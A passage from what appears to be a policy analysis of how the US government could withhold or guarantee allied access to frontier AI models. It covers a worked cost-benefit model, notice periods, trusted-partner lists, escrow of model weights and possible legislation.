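If Beijing did stop new releases, the models already published would remain available permanently, but their lag behind the frontier would grow by a month every month until somebody else released a stronger model. A four-month lag would reach eight months four months later, which in the example moves the option from a loss to a value of 2.8. Beijing would be most tempted to close its models in a fast world, when a lead is worth guarding, which is also when a longer lag would help Washington most. Even then, a Chinese company far behind the frontier might want to publish its weights to win users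 from leaders it could not match.

### American open-weight releases

American companies narrow their government's option when they publish weights. Besides Ergo, OpenAI has released GPT-oss-20b, and in July Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify it (Tunguz, 2026). The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models but reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If that is right, the framework covers only models the government could still withdraw.

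An open-weight release reduces the option only where the new model is better than the best one people can already download. Ergo's release probably reduced it little, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Ergo on two coding tests. The House committee chairs want more American open models so that companies do not depend on Chinese ones, and releases at this level would serve that aim with almost no effect on the option. Publishing the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra would reduce the option much more, because it would eliminate the lag for every buyer with enough chips.

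A government could turn this into a rule by letting companies publish any model no stronger than the best existing open-weight model and reviewing anything above that. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that a document attributed to DeepSeek similarly sorts models for release by comparing them with the strongest open-weight model and with the global frontier. An American version would need separate comparisons for hacking and biology, because an average score could hide a large increase in either capability. Chinese companies would also largely set the limit, since each stronger model they published would raise the level that American companies could publish without review.

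## Promises to allies and the freedom to withhold

A Frankfurt bank that is thinking of building on an American model wants to know whether the model will still be available in three years. Washington could fully reassure the bank only by promising never to cut it off, and keeping that promise would mean giving up the option to withhold. If Washington keeps an unlimited right to stop sales, the bank may buy elsewhere. In the worked example, a promise never to withhold scores 0, the same as selling without reservation. The unlimited right scores 2.8, or less if customers' distrust raises the holding cost.

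The promise is also hard to make believable. In the example, a government that broke it in a fast world would still gain 24 (0.6 of the full 40), and the bank can guess that the government would gain by breaking it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which one side would benefit from binding itself but can't stop itself from changing its mind later. A government does worst if it makes and keeps the promise but isn't believed, because it has given up the option and still loses cautious customers.

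A promise not to withhold models is easier to believe when AI progresses slowly, because the government then has little to gain from withholding them. In that case, the risk for customers is mostly a hasty or politically motivated order, and rules can make such orders rarer.

### One administration's word

An administration can make a promise in an executive order, a trade deal or a speech, and its successor can drop it in a day, but the export control statutes stay in force until Congress repeals them. In *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Chavez (2026) calls this asymmetry "permanent power, temporary restraint". A customer who signs a five-year contract in December 2026 will deal with a different president for almost three of those years.

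The US record on AI is not encouraging for allies. In 2023 President Biden ordered leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, then asked for something similar but voluntary in June 2026. The 18 close allies that the diffusion rule favoured lost their special status before most of the rule's requirements took effect.

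Some promises have lasted longer. In 2006 the *New York Times* revealed that the US Treasury was drawing European data from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment messages, and allied governments won European oversight of each request for data. An agreement on sending personal data from the EU to the United States still depends on Biden's order limiting American surveillance of foreigners. In both cases Europe could probably have punished a broken promise by withholding the data.

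Chavez thinks publicity can also make a promise harder to break. The Trump administration has promised the United Arab Emirates continued access to American chips as long as it keeps to agreed security terms, and officials have called the promise "ironclad". The promise isn't a law, but the government would now face consequences for dropping it without a good reason.

The most convincing promise not to withhold a technology was the United States' commitment to build GPS satellites physically unable to degrade the civilian signal. The equivalent for AI would be to give allies a model's weights, which would end the option to withhold that model.

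### The talks at Evian

Allied governments asked for an assurance within days of the June order. Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, were meeting at Evian-les-Bains in France. At the opening dinner, delegates talked, mainly with Lutnick, about a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban, according to diplomats quoted in *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

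Anthropic could have applied a list of companies at once, but that would reassure only the companies on it. A list of countries would reassure many more customers, but it would admit careless firms along with careful ones, and the provider would have to establish which country each user belongs to.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that a summit meeting between the leaders and the heads of AI companies did not address the order and ended inconclusively. Ten days after the dinner, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" in his partial exemption for Mythos 5, but the organisations that regained access to the model were American.

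The allies' request became less urgent once Lutnick lifted the ban on 30 June, but the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, as Axios pointed out in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The European Commission kept negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, and an EU delegation in Washington worked on the scope of a technology dialogue that would probably include frontier models. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should have a part in setting the controls "rather than having something that gets imposed".

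### What Pax Silica offers

Another possible source of assurance is Pax Silica, which the US State Department started in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan, and mentions the criticism that the initiative is non-binding. Members have said they will try to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology, but customers could not enforce this.

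On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. No EU country signed.

*US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (Times of Oman, 2026) reports that the signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies, including software and know-how, and critical infrastructure such as ports and energy networks. None of the reported terms is a pledge to keep AI models available. The closest is a line on the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies", which is very vague.

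If the declaration is relevant to models at all, it probably favours withholding them. The signatories want stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology from "undue access", and a frontier model's weights would fit that description. A future agreement could still cover access to models, perhaps through the proposed working group on security and resilience. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration leaves open how the governments will carry out their commitments.

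A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to join Pax Silica, work with the United States where they can and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain if governments did this, but his description fits what the EU has done since June.

### Rules on when and how to cut off access

Washington could offer allies less than a full guarantee. The possible arrangements differ mainly in what Washington would give up and who could hold it to its promises.

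Publishing the grounds for a cut-off would be one of the least restrictive commitments Washington could make to its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria because an unexplained letter creates the most uncertainty and pushes users towards rival suppliers. RUSI contrasts the classified test in Trump's June executive order with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in public law when officials may demand access to a model. By publishing criteria, Washington would lose some ability to act by surprise and some freedom to respond to dangers it had not listed. American courts could enforce the criteria if they were written into a statute or regulation, but a policy statement would not be binding.

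Chavez proposes specific grounds for cutting off an ally, including evading sanctions, passing technology to banned users, stealing model weights and serious breaches of security. Nearly all of these involve wrongdoing by the ally, so they would not justify withholding a model from a well-behaved Britain to keep a lead while AI was advancing quickly. Chavez would also allow limits on a whole model if the government justified their breadth and chose the narrowest form that worked. A government that wanted to protect a lead in AI research would have to meet that looser test.

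Allies have reason to care about the grounds for withholding technology. After the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Khan reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him, but later corrected this after reports that the company had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the service entirely.

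Washington would lose secrecy and a few days by consulting allies before a ban. Woodward and Rogoyski compare such consultation to the assurances that governments already give one another about supplies of energy and defence equipment. If Washington skipped the consultation, an ally could do little except protest. But a government that has to explain a ban to London and Tokyo beforehand may notice the ban's weaknesses sooner.

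A notice period would make cut-offs slower. Existing rules let Commerce revoke an export licence without notice, whereas Chavez would normally give the ally a warning and a chance to fix the problem, with a faster track for narrowly defined emergencies. A month's notice in June would probably have made the cut-off unnecessary, because Anthropic had its new filter ready within 18 days. But if the bypass had been as dangerous as Sacks claimed, attackers would have had those 18 days to use it. Customers could not enforce the notice period through their contracts with the provider, because a government order overrides those contracts.

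### What a month's notice is worth

The worked example gives a rough idea of how much notice a government can afford to promise. Suppose a binding promise halves the holding cost from 2 to 1 but delays any cut-off by one month. With an eight-month lag and a lead that must last ten months, the share of the gain still obtainable (s) falls from 0.6 to 0.5:

psG − k = 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 − 1 = 3.0

The promise saves 1, and each month that it delays action loses 0.8. With a one-month delay, it therefore raises the option's value from 2.8 to 3.0. With a two-month delay, s would fall to 0.4 and the value to 2.2. The break-even delay is 1.25 months.

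| Chance of a fast world | No promise | One-month delay | Two-month delay | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.5 months |
| 20% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.25 months |
| 30% | 5.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 0.8 months |

A government that thinks fast progress is likely should promise allies less notice before withholding models. If the chance of fast progress is above 25%, promising even one month's notice loses more than it saves.

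The halved holding cost is the least supported number here, because nobody has measured how much an assurance would calm foreign buyers. Europe still built Galileo after Clinton stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, which suggests that reassurance can come too late to change plans. If the promise lowered the holding cost only to 1.5, the break-even delay at a 20% chance of a fast world would be about 19 days.

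Notice could also prevent mistakes, a benefit the table leaves out. If it cut the chance of a mistaken lasting ban in a slow world from 20% to 10%, the option's value would rise by another 0.96, enough to offset 1.2 more months of delay. That might well be larger than the benefit of losing less trust.

### Guaranteeing part of the supply

Washington could also promise never to withhold older models. Foreigners kept access to Claude Opus 4.8 in June only because Lutnick had not named it. A guarantee for models that have been on sale for, say, eight months would give up very little, since open-weight models have usually caught up in overall ability by then. The guarantee should specify an age rather than cover the "previous model", which may be only ten weeks old when a company releases models as often as Anthropic does. It would also have to bind the company, which may want to retire the model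 to free up chips. Customers could enforce the company's part under their contracts, but only Congress could reliably stop a later administration from withdrawing the government's part.

A government that guarantees access to a list of trusted partners can still withhold models from everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski would at least keep cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries connected when general access stops. That would protect hospitals and power grids, but most of the customers whose spending is at stake would still lose access. Countries left off the list would also know that they could be cut off, and RUSI asks what recourse they would have. Commerce can usually remove a name from such a list as easily as it added it, so partners can rely on the list only as much as they can rely on the government that keeps it.

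The Chicago Policy Review essay proposes ranking allies and placing duties on both sides. An agreed framework would set out what determines an ally's level of access, when Washington may restrict it and how the ally is protected against sudden withdrawal. In return, allies with the best access would meet common cybersecurity standards, report incidents, check end users and limit what they pass on. Washington gives up the least under this arrangement, and it would benefit if allies leaked less. But the essay also expects access to become an alliance benefit that Washington can expand or withdraw, which is in tension with its aim of reserving withdrawal for emergencies.

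Each side can more easily enforce the other's duties when both have something to withhold. The Netherlands has ASML, the leading maker of the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan has the chipmaker TSMC. Woodward and Rogoyski think allies should use these strengths to bargain for enforceable guarantees of continued supply. Most countries have nothing comparable. The Chicago Policy Review essay also warns that the more indispensable a foreign supplier becomes, the more pressure the US government faces to build its own.

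An assurance would not depend on Washington's continued goodwill if the ally already had a copy of the model. Microsoft has committed to keeping a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if the company were forced to stop service. A similar escrow arrangement for AI would leave a model's weights with a trustee abroad, who would release them after a cut-off. Washington would give up the option to withhold that model, and there would be another copy that could be stolen. It would give up much less by allowing escrow for a model that open-weight rivals already match, though the arrangement would also be worth less to the ally.

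Hosting a model in Europe without handing over control gives the partner less protection against a cut-off. EU residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, and Google offers a version of its cloud that can run disconnected from outside networks. Chavez says such products can't stop a cut-off, but they can slow it, make it harder to hide and give the partner grounds to challenge it.

Allies can also protect themselves without any promise. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend having at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, storing an open-weight model locally, and regularly practicing switching over. Each ally would need enough chips to run the local model, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3. An ally with these backups would probably be less afraid to buy American models, but it could also drop them more easily.

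### The case for full discretion

US officials have shown little interest in binding themselves. When The National asked about the Anthropic order in June, a State Department representative replied that American dominance in technology and protecting critical technologies can go together, and that Pax Silica rests on that understanding (*At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). Experts cited in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) thought that deciding access "on the fly" was undermining the effort to sell American AI.

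A better argument for discretion than the State Department's is that notice would encourage competitors to rush to distill a model before access ends. A month's public warning could be enough time, since Moonshot needed only weeks with Fable 5. The loss would then be larger than the table suggests, because the table counts only the delay. Washington could reduce the problem by warning a few governments in confidence, or by limiting suspicious accounts as soon as the notice period began.

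Published criteria may also miss the next danger. A list written in 2025 might not have covered what Mythos Preview could do. An emergency clause would fix this, but a government could call nearly anything an emergency, and the officials behind the June order evidently thought they faced one.

Promising access also reduces its value as a bargaining tool. Trump told Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot", and Axios described his approach to alliances as transactional. If the aim is to bargain, uncertainty about access is useful, at least until customers have another supplier.

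Finally, the June order may have been a one-off. Woodward and Rogoyski take this objection seriously, since exemptions followed within weeks and companies have a strong interest in preventing a repeat, but they answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. Commerce has not issued a second order in the five months since, which is some evidence that the first was a one-off. But if officials don't expect to need the power again, they would give up little by promising to use it sparingly.

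The objection about distillers is a good reason to keep notice periods short, but it doesn't apply to published criteria or to a guarantee for older models. Those two promises would limit the government least if AI advances quickly, and they seem worth offering even if foreign buyers only partly trust them.

### Making a promise last

Chavez would start with the American AI Exports Program and write limits on cut-offs into each sale the government supports. He would first test this approach in Europe on the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud and AI services into four levels of assurance and require government agencies to use higher levels for sensitive work. American companies would struggle to reach the top levels because the US government has power over them. Chavez argues that if their services still failed to qualify after Washington had accepted these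 limits, the EU's rules would look like industrial policy.

That test seems too generous to Washington. A European official could reasonably object that a clause in a sales contract is still a promise by one administration. Chavez accepts this and wants Congress to write the limits into law once they have proved workable. A statute would be much harder to undo, and it could give foreign customers or the companies serving them a right to challenge a cut-off in an American court.

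The Remote Access Security Act would be a natural place for such limits, because Congress could give Commerce authority over remote use and attach the conditions in the same vote. This would give the allies a more reliable promise and Commerce the firm legal basis it lacked in June.
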